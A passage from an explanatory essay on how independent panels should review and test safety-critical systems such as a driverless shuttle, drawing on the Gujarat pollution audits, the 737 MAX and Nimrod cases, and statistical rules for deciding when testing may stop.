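Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old rules. Auditors there had reported 7% of plants over the legal limit for particles from boiler chimneys, but the colleges found 59% over it. Auditors had reported 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where the colleges found only 19%. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant meeting the standard. The reforms cut such false readings by about 80%.

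Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants with the new rules. This is strong evidence that the new rules changed how firms reported, not just which firms were chosen. The plants with the new rules also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

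Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each change contributed, because they introduced the changes as a package. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay mattered, but every auditor in the reformed system got it at the same time. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor can take a higher fee and still misreport if nobody checks the readings, and checks do little if an auditor still needs a reputation for leniency to win the next client.

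For the shuttle, the experiment is good evidence that reviewers will shade their reports to suit a client who can drop them. It is much weaker evidence about how large an improvement to expect:

- A college could measure the same chimney again and get close to the truth. If a panel reports that it found no more faults, a second panel that also finds none may simply have missed the same ones.
- The auditors could have reported the right number by taking the sample and writing down the result. A challenger can be honest and hard-working and never think of the white coat against snow. Better incentives cure dishonesty and laziness, but they don't supply the missing idea.
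- In the first year, 42 audit firms with similar skills worked at the plants. A small country may have only a few people who can examine a driving system, and a large certifier may have more to lose from one false certificate than a small audit firm does. Duflo and colleagues agree that a concentrated market gives auditors a stronger reason to protect their reputation, but they note that recent American history suggests this isn't enough without oversight.

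### The 737 MAX: certifiers on the maker's payroll

In March 2017, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed within the next two years, killing 189 people in Indonesia and 157 in Ethiopia, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). On both flights, an automatic function called MCAS had activated. It moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the aircraft's nose down.

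The FAA asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, to examine how it had certified the 737 MAX's flight controls. JATR published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Boeing first designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed. It later extended MCAS to low speeds and made it much more aggressive, but did not update some of the certification documents to match.

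American law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that supervised it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers. The FAA at first delegated the acceptance of about 40% of the 737 MAX's certification plans, and later delegated more. It initially reviewed safety documents related to MCAS itself, but later delegated those too.

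The Boeing engineers who acted for the FAA worked inside the company whose aircraft they were judging and took no government salary, so neither their supervision nor their pay was independent of Boeing. An FAA order required units like theirs to work without undue pressure, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) found signs of it. The engineers had to try to resolve any difficulty inside Boeing before involving the FAA's experts. They could contact the FAA directly to clarify a technical point, but then had to give their unit a summary of the conversation.

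JATR concluded that the extent of delegation, a common practice around the world, does not compromise safety if the authority is sufficiently involved. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which the majority party's staff prepared in 2020, was harsher, blaming "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" along with Boeing's technical assumptions and lack of transparency. FAA managers also sometimes overruled the agency's own technical experts, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, so public employment alone would not have guaranteed that an expert's judgment prevailed.

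Independence would not have removed a mistaken assumption either. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds if MCAS activated by mistake. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would move the stabiliser about 1.1 degrees in that time, which a pilot should be able to overcome. If the pilots took eight seconds, it would move about 2.2 degrees. The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test flights, which allowed one second to notice a fault and three to react. JATR found no studies to support those figures, and a NASA study of airline pilots had found substantially longer times. An FAA engineer with no ties to Boeing might well have accepted the four seconds because they came from the FAA's own guidance.

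A duty to attack the design would have given someone a reason to question that number. An obvious test was to trigger MCAS falsely in a simulator, with the accompanying alarms, while ordinary airline pilots who did not expect it were flying. JATR believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would likely have led to a safer design. But a challenger would have needed to understand MCAS, which Boeing's documents described in scattered fragments, and would also have needed the power to make Boeing respond. According to AirInsight's (2020) summary of the House report, people inside Boeing raised concerns about MCAS, and Boeing dismissed them or dealt with them inadequately. A challenger who could report only to Boeing's managers might have been ignored too, but one with full access and a direct route to an authority prepared to withhold the certificate would probably have got the aircraft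 changed.

### The Nimrod: an outside adviser who did not look

The Nimrod case is almost the reverse, because the reviewer that failed came from outside. On 2 September 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, led the official inquiry and published its report, *The Nimrod Review*, in 2009. He later recalled in a speech that fuel had leaked onto hot pipes in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression (Haddon-Cave, 2017).

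The aircraft had a safety case, which British military rules had required since 2002. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote the first two phases between 2001 and 2005, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence wrote the third. The defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. According to an extract from the review in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, this work was the best opportunity to catch design flaws that had lain dormant for years. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It was full of errors and missed the main dangers.

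BAE Systems presented its work on the Nimrod safety case as finished when many hazards were still open or unclassified. QinetiQ endorsed that work without reading BAE Systems' reports. Haddon-Cave also found that many people assumed the Nimrod must be safe because it had flown successfully for about 30 years, and that this assumption turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise.

QinetiQ would have passed a simple check for independence from the manufacturer, because it was a separate company from BAE Systems with its own management, and its client was the ministry. But the ministry's project team had co-written the safety case, so QinetiQ's client had an interest in seeing the work finished. QinetiQ even more clearly lacked independent assumptions, which matters because an adviser who already believes an aircraft is safe has little reason to read a long report on how it might catch fire.

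Here, a duty to attack the safety case would very probably have made a difference. An adviser who had to submit a list of attempts to refute it would have had to read it. The adviser would naturally have started with the open hazards, or with the rupture of a hot-air duct on another Nimrod in November 2004, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call". Following up the rupture would have meant asking what lay near the ducts and whether fuel could reach them. QinetiQ could have asked this without the protection from the manufacturer's managers that the Boeing engineers needed.

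The remedies that followed were mostly organisational. In a statement in December 2009, Haddon-Cave welcomed the government's decision to accept 80 of his 84 recommendations, including one for a new independent authority for military airworthiness. QinetiQ commissioned its own review and appointed a group safety director, according to GovCon Wire (2010). None of these measures ensures that the next adviser will read the reports, so a panel's contract should specify the work it must do as well as the ties it must avoid.

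### What outsiders don't know

Defenders of delegation reply that outsiders know less. JATR described delegation as a way for authorities to draw on a larger pool of expertise, and found that some FAA engineers had limited knowledge of key technical features of the 737 MAX. If the FAA had left every document to those 24 engineers, its review might have been more independent but less well informed. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* reports that Haddon-Cave, who led the Nimrod inquiry, proposed that future risk cases be "home-grown", so he too did not want to leave the thinking to outsiders, in his case consultants.

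Full separation also stops useful conversations. The engineer who trained the shuttle's perception system may know that it struggles with bicycles at dusk, and may mention this to a colleague over lunch but not to an outside panel if the company's lawyer is in the meeting. If the rules forbid any contact, the panel has to discover the problem by itself.

But a panel can have separate authority and still have access to information. Boeing's arrangement was the opposite, since the certifying engineers had little separation from the company's management and its procedures hindered them from talking to the authority. For the shuttle, the panel could be free to question the maker's engineers, and they could be free to speak to it in confidence, while the maker would have no say over the panel's pay, membership or conclusions.

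The order in which a panel learns things can also help keep it independent. Sion and April propose that a checker first write tests from the specification alone and freeze them, then read the code and add more. The shuttle's challengers could begin with the route and its traffic, before the maker's engineers explain why, for example, low sun is not a problem. They could then read the training records and design tests around the gaps. The maker would get enough detail to reproduce each failure but would not see the other tests, so it could not tune the shuttle to pass them. This takes more time than a single examination, and tests written without inside knowledge are sometimes wrong. Sion and April's fresh checker occasionally rejected correct behaviour because it had misread the specification.

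### Remedies and their costs

**Random assignment** would stop the shuttle's maker from choosing a lenient panel. An authority could keep a list of 30 experts, six in each of five fields, and draw one from each field. That allows 7,776 different panels, each with the right mix of skills. Newly drawn experts would have to learn how the system works, however. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may be better where such learning takes long, as when an accountant learns a client's books. A panel could serve for the length of a three-year certificate, after which the authority would draw a new one. With only 30 experts on the list, a maker could still fund research at most of their laboratories, so the authority would also have to limit grants.

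**Payment through a common fund** breaks the direct link between a verdict and the fee. Makers would pay into the fund, which would pay every panel a rate fixed in advance, whether the system passed or failed. In Gujarat, the fixed fee was nearly twice what plants had been paying, because the old price didn't cover honest work. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the full cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant, including the equipment that plants bought to cut pollution, against benefits of about $7,300. Examining a driving system would cost far more than three days of sampling, and a small shuttle maker might struggle to pay its share. Whoever runs the fund also gains influence. If a ministry that wants driverless buses controls the budget, it can deny a difficult panel the test days it needs without dismissing anyone.

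**Published dissent** protects members who are outvoted. The FAA invited JATR's members to submit recommendations whether or not the rest agreed, and JATR published the compilation. On the shuttle's panel, a member who was still worried about the school crossing could publish the reason and describe the test that would settle it, which would make the objection harder for the maker to hide. But publication may reveal trade secrets or show the maker which tests to prepare for, so the panel would have to withhold some details until it had finished. Named dissenters may also face pressure from employers and funders, and a member who fears blame may dissent on everything to be safe, leaving readers unable to tell which worries are serious.

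**Rewards for failures found** give challengers a reason to keep looking when everyone else wants to finish. But if the panel were paid €1,000 for every failure, a challenger could repeat the same missed-pedestrian test with twenty different coats, or throw dummies in front of the shuttle too late for any vehicle to stop. The authority would need to pay only once for each underlying cause, and only for tests that a safe driver could pass. Someone would have to settle disputes over both conditions. A bounty also gives the panel a financial interest in finding failures, which a maker will use to discredit genuine findings.

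Paying auditors for accuracy in Gujarat avoided that bias, because they lost money for reporting too much pollution as well as too little. A panel could be paid in a similar way if a separate team planted faults in a copy of the shuttle's software, as Sion and April did with their three services. A panel that found 14 of 20 planted faults would earn more than one that found 6, and false alarms would reduce its pay. The authority would also get an estimate of the panel's detection rate, which it needs to judge how far to trust a clean record. The planting team would need full access to the software and the skill to invent realistic faults. If the faults were too easy to find, the authority would pay bonuses to a weak panel and trust it more than it should.

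## When testing may stop: rules based on counting failures

Even a well-paid panel with a known detection rate has to decide when to stop testing. Nessler and colleagues let it stop once its members are convinced, without setting a number of tests. The companies that build driving systems have no single rule either. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several of them, found that they combine requirements, performance measures, comparisons with human drivers and engineering judgement. Under ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle has broken, testing ends when the likelihood of meeting an unknown hazardous scenario is "sufficiently small", according to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023). The standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but sets no numerical threshold. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues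 (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, count stopping rules among the fundamental unanswered questions in scenario testing.

Statisticians, ecologists and software testers offer more definite stopping rules. Each rule uses a count of failures to justify stopping, but it assumes that testers chose their tests in a certain way, and challengers often violate that assumption.

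### A run without failures

The simplest rule is to stop after a fixed number of passes. Kalra and Paddock's calculation for miles works for tests too. At 95% confidence, the highest failure probability p that n random tests without a failure leave open is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

After 300 passes, p is about 1%, which is a weak guarantee for a shuttle bus. If each test stands for one trip and the shuttle makes 30 trips a day, it could still fail every three or four days. Lowering p to one in a million takes about 3 million passes.

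*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through an example of this kind from ISO 21448, for automatic emergency braking. The hazard is braking for no reason, because the car behind may not stop in time. The example takes the average distance people drive between rear-end crashes and multiplies it by a safety factor. Suppose that distance is 500,000 km on roads like the shuttle's, and the panel chooses a factor of two. The shuttle may then brake without reason at most once in a million kilometres, and to show this it has to drive about 3 million kilometres without doing so once. The paper also reviews the known ways to shorten such road tests. It finds that all of them have gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none can fully replace driving on the road.

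The rule requires independent random draws from the situations the shuttle will meet, and a shuttle that stays the same throughout. Suppose the panel's 300 tests include 100 variations on a child at the school crossing. Those 100 results are closer to one result repeated than to 100 independent ones, and they reveal little about merging. The difficulty of challenge tests doesn't make 300 passes count for more, because most of the systems that Li and colleagues tested could pass a hard case and fail an easier one. Passing 300 challenge tests therefore doesn't establish a reliability percentage for the route.

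### Overlap between challengers

The earlier estimate of undiscovered faults from two challengers' overlap assumed that both were equally good at finding them. Capture–recapture, which software engineers borrowed from biology, works without that assumption. Biologists catch some animals, mark them, let them go and then catch a second batch. If half of the second batch carry marks, the first batch was probably about half of the population. If one challenger finds n₁ weaknesses, another finds n₂ and m are on both lists, the estimated total is:

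N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the first challenger finds 12 weaknesses in the shuttle, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second challenger found half of the weaknesses on the first one's list. If the second challenger also found half of all the weaknesses, there are 20 in total. Together the two found 16 different weaknesses, so 4 have not been found. A panel could agree to stop testing when this estimate falls below one.

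With so few weaknesses, a small change in the number the challengers shared changes the estimate a lot. If they had five weaknesses in common, the estimate would be 24 in total, with 7 unseen. If they had seven in common, it would be about 17, with 2 unseen.

Challengers who think alike make the estimate too low. Suppose there are 20 weaknesses, but both challengers have read the same accident reports and look in the same places, so their lists of 12 and 10 weaknesses have 9 in common. The formula gives 13.3, and the lists contain 13 different weaknesses, so the challengers conclude that they have found practically everything, although 7 are left. A shared blind spot makes the error larger. If the shuttle has 40 weaknesses and both challengers are machine-learning researchers who would never notice 20 of them, the formula can only estimate how many weaknesses they could notice. They might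 again find 12 and 10, with 6 in common, and report 4 unseen weaknesses when there are 24.

The formula can also overestimate the number of weaknesses. If one challenger tests perception and the other tests planning, they may find only one weakness in common, and the formula then gives an estimate of 120. The overlap is informative only if both challengers have searched the whole system independently.

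*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) compared capture-recapture estimates with the actual number of defects in real requirements documents. The estimates tended to be too low, and with fewer than four inspectors they were rather inaccurate. Briand and colleagues recommended a variant, the jackknife, that allows for some defects being harder to find than others. In its simplest form, it takes the number of weaknesses that only one of k challengers found, multiplies it by (k − 1)/k and adds the result to the total found so far. If four challengers find 16 weaknesses, 8 of them each found by only one challenger, the estimate is 16 + 8 × 3/4, or 22.

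Later papers disagree about which variant is best. *Investigation of the Effect of the Number of Inspectors* found that a different family of estimators suited inspections best and needed the fewest people. *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture-recapture model* (2006) uses the measured correlation between inspectors instead of assuming they are independent. No variant can reveal a weakness that none of the challengers can detect.

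Planting known faults avoids part of this problem, in the same way that marking animals helps estimate a population. If the panel finds 14 of 20 planted faults and 7 real ones, it has probably found about 70% of the real faults too, which means there are about 10 in total and about 3 still to find. This estimate doesn't require the challengers to be independent of one another, but the planted faults must be as hard to find as the real ones.

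Briand and colleagues also describe asking inspectors at the end whether the document needs another inspection, which is much closer to the Austrian approach. In an earlier study, inspectors guessed what share of the defects they had caught, and their median error was zero. The guesses were therefore not biased in one direction, though any single guess could be far off. The objection to relying on such guesses alone was that they make the decision less transparent. With a fixed quota of defects, inspectors may be tempted to find just enough to pass.

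### The discovery curve

A count of weaknesses does not measure how often each one affects users. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) points out that ten defects behind an obscure menu threaten fewer users than one defect on the sign-in screen. It instead estimates the probability that the next user meets a defect nobody has seen yet.

The method is the Good–Turing estimator, which The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces to Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good, who broke German naval ciphers during the Second World War. It needs only the number of tests, n, and the number of kinds of failure that occurred exactly once, f₁:

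chance of a new kind on the next test ≈ f₁ / n

If 400 random tests of the shuttle show five kinds of failure exactly once each, the estimated chance that the next test will show a new kind is 5/400, or 1.25%. This is because, if we shuffled the 400 results, the last one would show a new kind of failure only if that kind appeared nowhere else, which is true of five results out of 400.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this to fuzzing, in which a program feeds another program millions of randomly altered inputs. Böhme ran a fuzzer for a week on a software library that reads images and counted the different paths the inputs took through the code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 had occurred exactly once, and the chance was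 below 1 in a million.

The fuzzer displayed the time since the last new path, which was misleading. It fell from 18 minutes at the first reading to 31 seconds at the second, although discoveries had become about ten times rarer. Böhme found that estimates based on this interval could change by four orders of magnitude within seconds. A panel that stops testing because it has found nothing new for a week is relying on the same measure.

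The total number of kinds of failure, including those not yet seen, can also be estimated as roughly S + f₁²/(2f₂), where S is the number of kinds seen so far, f₁ the number seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. If the shuttle has shown 14 kinds of failure, five of them once and three of them twice, the estimate is about 18. Early estimates can be far off. In Böhme's run, the formula gave about 6,370 paths after 12 hours but 5,408 after the full week, by which time the fuzzer had found 5,392.

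If a shuttle passes all 400 tests, no kind of failure has occurred once, so the method's estimate is zero, even though the failure probability could still be as high as 0.75% under the zero-failure rule. Böhme avoids this problem by counting every new path, whether or not the program crashes on it. A panel could likewise count new kinds of behaviour, such as stopping halfway through a turn.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas show that the estimate is slightly too high on average, which is the safer direction, but a single estimate can easily be too low. They simulated a program with 20 equally common bugs. After 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 29.3%, while the true chance of a new bug was 27.7%. The estimate was at least as high as the true chance in only 53% of the runs, but this rose to 89% after 100 encounters.

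They also insist that the estimate applies only to tests chosen the same way. If the 400 tests are random trips, 1.25% is the chance that the next trip reveals a new kind of failure. If a fuzzer chose them, it is the chance that the fuzzer's next input reveals one, which may have little to do with the chance in ordinary driving.

### When testers learn from what they find

With human challengers, the estimate loses even that meaning, because they follow up what they find. Suppose the panel repeats each of the five single failures with two slight variations, and all ten variations fail in the same way. After 410 tests, no kind of failure has occurred only once, so the estimate has dropped from 1.25% to zero. But the ten extra tests gave the panel information only about the five failures it already knew.

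Modern fuzzers have the same problem, because they build new inputs from earlier ones that produced interesting behaviour. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this adaptive bias and show that it makes the ordinary estimators systematically and substantially understate the risk. An engineer who stops when the estimate reaches the permitted level might have needed to search for orders of magnitude longer. They developed corrected estimators for fuzzers, which adapt according to a program that anyone can read, but nobody can write down how a challenger will react to a near miss.

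One suggestion is to wait until the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice, on the theory that adapting makes little difference by then. The proof that there are then no more unseen kinds than kinds seen once assumes that all kinds are equally common, which the shuttle's failures surely are not. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, February 2026) sets out a plan to test whether the rule works in practice.

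The estimate can also be too high. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the hundredth run enters a rarely used part of a program and reaches over a thousand new pieces of code. The Good–Turing estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that contain something seen only once, rather than the things themselves. In their experiments, a tester who relied on the old estimate wasted seven times as much time before stopping. If all five of the shuttle's single failures came from one drive through fog, they would count as one under the new method, and the estimate would be 1/400, or 0.25%.

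So the panel can use the discovery curve, but only for its random tests. It should keep the challenge tests and their follow-ups in a separate record.

### Covering every type of scenario

Another definition of "enough" is that the tests have included every type of scenario. Florian Hauer and colleagues treated this as a coupon-collector problem in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (2019). A child collecting a set of 20 football cards, with one random card per packet, needs far more than 20 packets because the later ones mostly contain duplicates. With M equally common types, the average number of draws needed to get them all is M × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M). For 20 types this is about 72, and a 95% chance of having them all takes about 117.

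The rarest road scenarios determine how many trips the panel needs. If a type of scenario occurs on a fraction q of trips, the probability that it occurs on none of k random trips is (1 − q)ᵏ. For example, if a child runs out from behind a school bus on one trip in 1,000, the panel needs nearly 3,000 trips for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once.

*Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs* (2026) uses the same expression for safety requirements that a system can violate. It gives each requirement a weight for severity and adds up the weights of the violations that the tests can be expected to have missed. Suppose the shuttle has three weaknesses:

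| Chance that a random test exposes it | Weight | Expected weight still hidden after 500 tests | After 3,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 in 200 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 6.1 | 0.5 |

After 500 tests, the panel can expect to have found more than two of the three weaknesses, but nearly half of the total weight of 14 is still undiscovered because the most dangerous weakness is also the rarest.

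The arithmetic requires a complete list of types, and there isn't one. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, reviewed 86 papers and knew of no method that completely defines an operating domain. Challengers can also stage all 20 listed types in 20 tests instead of waiting for them to turn up by chance, but then the number of tests is no longer evidence that the list is complete. For that evidence, the panel needs recordings of ordinary traffic on the route, to which it can apply the Good–Turing estimate. If 400 recorded trips include five unlisted types that occur once each, the next trip has about a 1.25% chance of including a new unlisted type.

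A complete list would not be enough either, because one pass covers very little of a type. All eight systems that Li and colleagues tested could change their behaviour when the same manoeuvre began from a slightly later point.

*WM-Cov* (2026) combines coverage with discovery in a written stopping rule for simulators that generate scenes with a trained model. Testing may stop when, over a recent window of tests, three quantities have fallen below limits that the tester chose:

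- the growth in coverage
- the number of new kinds of genuine failure
- the width of the uncertainty interval around the failure probability

Testing may stop only if few of the results are artefacts of the simulator and no required category has an unresolved gap. This is a clear rule for deciding when more tests would teach the panel little, but meeting it doesn't show that the system is good enough. For example, an interval of 19% to 21% for the failure rate is narrow, but a shuttle that fails a fifth of its tests is too unsafe to carry passengers.

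### Starting from what the experts already believe

All these rules assume that the panel knew nothing about the shuttle when the counting began. Conservative Bayesian inference lets the panel use what it already knew. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) adapted the method to self-driving cars and to road records that include a few failures. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extended it to cases in which the software or the place of use changes.

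Bayesian inference starts with a degree of belief, the prior, and updates it with each result. It normally needs a complete prior, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate. Few experts have such detailed beliefs, and choosing a convenient curve for them introduces assumptions that nobody can justify. When testing finds no failures, those assumptions can determine the conclusion.

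Zhao and colleagues instead ask for one statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the death rate is no higher than our engineering target". They also assume a tiny minimum rate, since a tyre can always burst. Many priors fit the statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion. When no deaths have occurred, this prior puts 90% of the probability exactly on the target and the other 10% at the limit the panel wants to rule out, where doubt is hardest to remove.

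Let θ be the prior confidence, ε the target rate, p the limit and c the confidence the panel wants to reach. For rates this low, the number of death-free miles comes to:

n = ln[ (c / (1 − c)) × ((1 − θ) / θ) ] / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues set p at the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε a hundred times lower. With 90% prior confidence, reaching 95% confidence takes 69 million death-free miles, a quarter of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated without a prior. With 10% prior confidence, it takes 476 million, more than with no prior at all.

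For less serious failures, the required distances are short enough for a shuttle to drive. If the target is one failure in 10,000 miles and the limit is one in 1,000, strong prior confidence reduces the requirement from about 3,000 miles to about 830. A shuttle that covers 150 miles a day would need six days instead of 20. A panel could accept a limit of one failure in 1,000 miles for needless stops, but not for collisions.

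The method is conservative about the shape of the prior, but it takes θ as given. If the panel says 90% and the evidence justified only 50%, the calculation has no way of correcting it. The table applies the formula to that mistake:

| Prior confidence the evidence justifies | Death-free miles needed for 95% | Confidence justified after 69 million |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million | 95% |
| 50% | 273 million | 68% |
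| 10% | 476 million | 19% |

A panel that overstates its prior would stop at 69 million miles in all three cases and report 95%.

Zhao and colleagues suggest deriving θ from how many similar systems that went through similar checks proved free of safety faults in long use. They expect strong priors mainly where a simple safety system, built without machine learning, can stop the vehicle. Engineers can verify such a system by conventional methods.

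Challenge tests can also legitimately enter the statistics here. In the earlier example, a clean record cut the probability of a serious fault from 50% to 9% if the panel's detection rate was nine in ten, and to 41% if it was three in ten. If a shuttle without a serious fault would meet the engineering target, the shuttle then needs about 60 million death-free miles after a clean record from the first panel and about 240 million after one from the second. Knowing the panel's detection rate can therefore greatly reduce the driving required. Even so, one village shuttle would need more than a thousand years to cover 60 million miles, so the method helps a large fleet, or a small one with a modest target.

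The reduction also disappears quickly after a failure. Suppose one person has died and the panel wants to show a fatality rate about 60% below the human one. This takes 3.88 billion miles with the 90% prior, but 1.15 billion in an ordinary Bayesian calculation with a flat prior. These figures differ because the least favourable prior changes with the evidence.

### Too many rare surprises

Finding and repairing failures one at a time works only if there are few enough of them. In *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), Philip Koopman argued that the surprises on real roads may have a heavy tail, meaning a large share of the risk comes from a huge number of events that are each extremely rare.

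Two hypothetical shuttles each fail on one trip in 1,000. The first has 10 kinds of failure, each occurring once in 10,000 trips. The second has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 million trips. Testers run 50,000 random trips with each shuttle, and the maker then perfectly repairs every kind of failure they saw. The first shuttle's expected failure rate falls by more than 99%. The second shuttle fails about 50 times during testing, and nearly all of these failures are of different kinds. Repairing them leaves almost all of the 100,000 kinds in place, so the shuttle still fails about once in 1,000 trips.

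The Good–Turing estimate is close to zero for the first shuttle and about 50/50,000 for the second. The second shuttle's next trip is therefore as likely to bring a new kind of failure as its first trip was, even though its repair log looks more impressive, with 50 faults removed instead of 10. A panel that sees almost every kind of failure only once should not expect to find them all.

But we can't determine from the estimator how the tail continues beyond what the tests have reached. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas cite a proof that nobody can consistently estimate the probability of unseen kinds without an assumption about the tail. Böhme notes that programs contain enormous numbers of "species", most of them rare, which gives some reason to take Koopman seriously. A short fixed route must have fewer surprises than a whole country, though nobody has counted them. If the tail is heavy,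 a design that stops safely when it meets something unfamiliar will probably do more than another thousand challenge tests, because it doesn't depend on anyone having anticipated the surprise.

### Stopping when the results look good

A correct formula gives a wrong answer if the panel uses the test results to decide when to stop. Suppose the panel demands 300 passes in a row and restarts the count after each failure, without any change to the shuttle. A shuttle that fails 2% of its tests has only a 0.2% chance of passing the first 300. But if the maker may keep trying, a run of 300 passes will eventually occur, on average after about 21,000 tests. A simulator that runs 100,000 trips a day would complete that many in about five hours.

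A more respectable version extends the test a little after each failure. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%, a panel that fixes the number of tests in advance needs 299 tests with no failures, 473 with one or 628 with two. If the panel instead tries these numbers in turn, a shuttle that fails exactly 1% of its tests has three chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to 9%. The panel can keep that probability within 5% by dividing the 5% among the three stopping points, which raises the first number from 299 to 408.

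Automatic searches have the same problem. *Make Full Use of Testing Information* (2025) describes a search for dangerous cases of a car cutting in, which checked whether to stop every 250 tests after the first 500. One of its two stopping indicators passed the threshold of 0.9 several times while a separate reference score showed that the search was still inadequate. The search would have stopped too early if the rule had not required both indicators to agree, which they did after 2,750 tests.

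Bayesian methods are less sensitive to this problem because the updated belief depends on all the results and not on why the tester stopped, as long as nobody leaves any out. A panel loses this protection if it adjusts its prior after seeing the results.

### Repairing a failure and keeping the count

Suppose the shuttle passes 250 random tests and fails the next one. The maker repairs the fault, and the new version passes 50 more. Someone then reports 300 passes and one corrected fault, but only the last 50 passes came from the version that will carry passengers. After 50 passes, that version's failure probability could still be almost 6%.

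The maker will object that the repair was small and that throwing away 250 good results is wasteful. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much testing the new version would need, depending on how confident the assessors are that it is no worse than the old one. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million death-free miles, just enough for 95% confidence. If the assessors are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. At 99% confidence, it needs about 19 million miles of its own, and at 80%, about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the old version's mileage because the assessors began with 90% confidence that the old version met the target, but are only 80% confident that the new one is at least as good as the old.

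A falling failure rate does not replace these miles. Zhao and colleagues fitted growth models to 51 months of Waymo's records of human drivers taking over from the software, which Waymo kept updating during that time. They consider such models useful for planning tests but argue against basing safety decisions on them. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that each software version needs some road testing of its own.

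Challenge tests need a restart too, for a different reason. If the shuttle fails its 21st challenge and the maker retrains the network, the panel should repeat the first 20 challenges and also try new variants of the 21st, because the retraining may have damaged something that worked.

Sometimes the maker finds no fault to repair and calls the failure bad luck. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many more failure-free miles would restore the earlier claim after one death. With their engineering target, the number approaches 9.2 billion for a system that already has an extremely long failure-free record.

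### A rule the shuttle's panel could write down

The traps are easier to avoid if the panel separates searching from measuring. During the search, the challengers may adapt as they like and the maker may repair anything. During the measurement, the software stays fixed and the tests are random. Before the first test, the panel could sign a rule like this:

1. Five challengers from different fields search the whole system separately. Each runs at least 40 challenge tests and keeps a list. They also search a copy of the software with 20 planted faults.
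2. The search may end when they have found at least 16 of the planted faults and no more than two real weaknesses are on only one list. By the jackknife, fewer than two then remain unseen. Otherwise new challengers join and the search continues.
3. The maker repairs the weaknesses. The panel repeats every earlier challenge test and adds new variants of those the shuttle failed. From then on, nobody changes the software.
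4. A separate team draws 3 million simulated trips from a distribution that it fixed before the search began. A single failure to yield to a pedestrian means that the shuttle has not passed.
5. The same team draws 60 scenes from those trips at random and stages them on a track. In every scene, the shuttle must stop within one metre of where it stopped in simulation.
6. After any change to the software, steps 3 to 5 start again from zero. The maker may attempt the measurement twice.
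7. If the time or money runs out first, the panel reports that it could not show the shuttle to be safe enough.

The numbers are debatable, but the panel must settle them before it sees any results. The limit of two attempts matters because a shuttle whose failure rate is right at the permitted limit has a 5% chance of passing each attempt. With ten attempts, its chance of passing at least once would be 40%.

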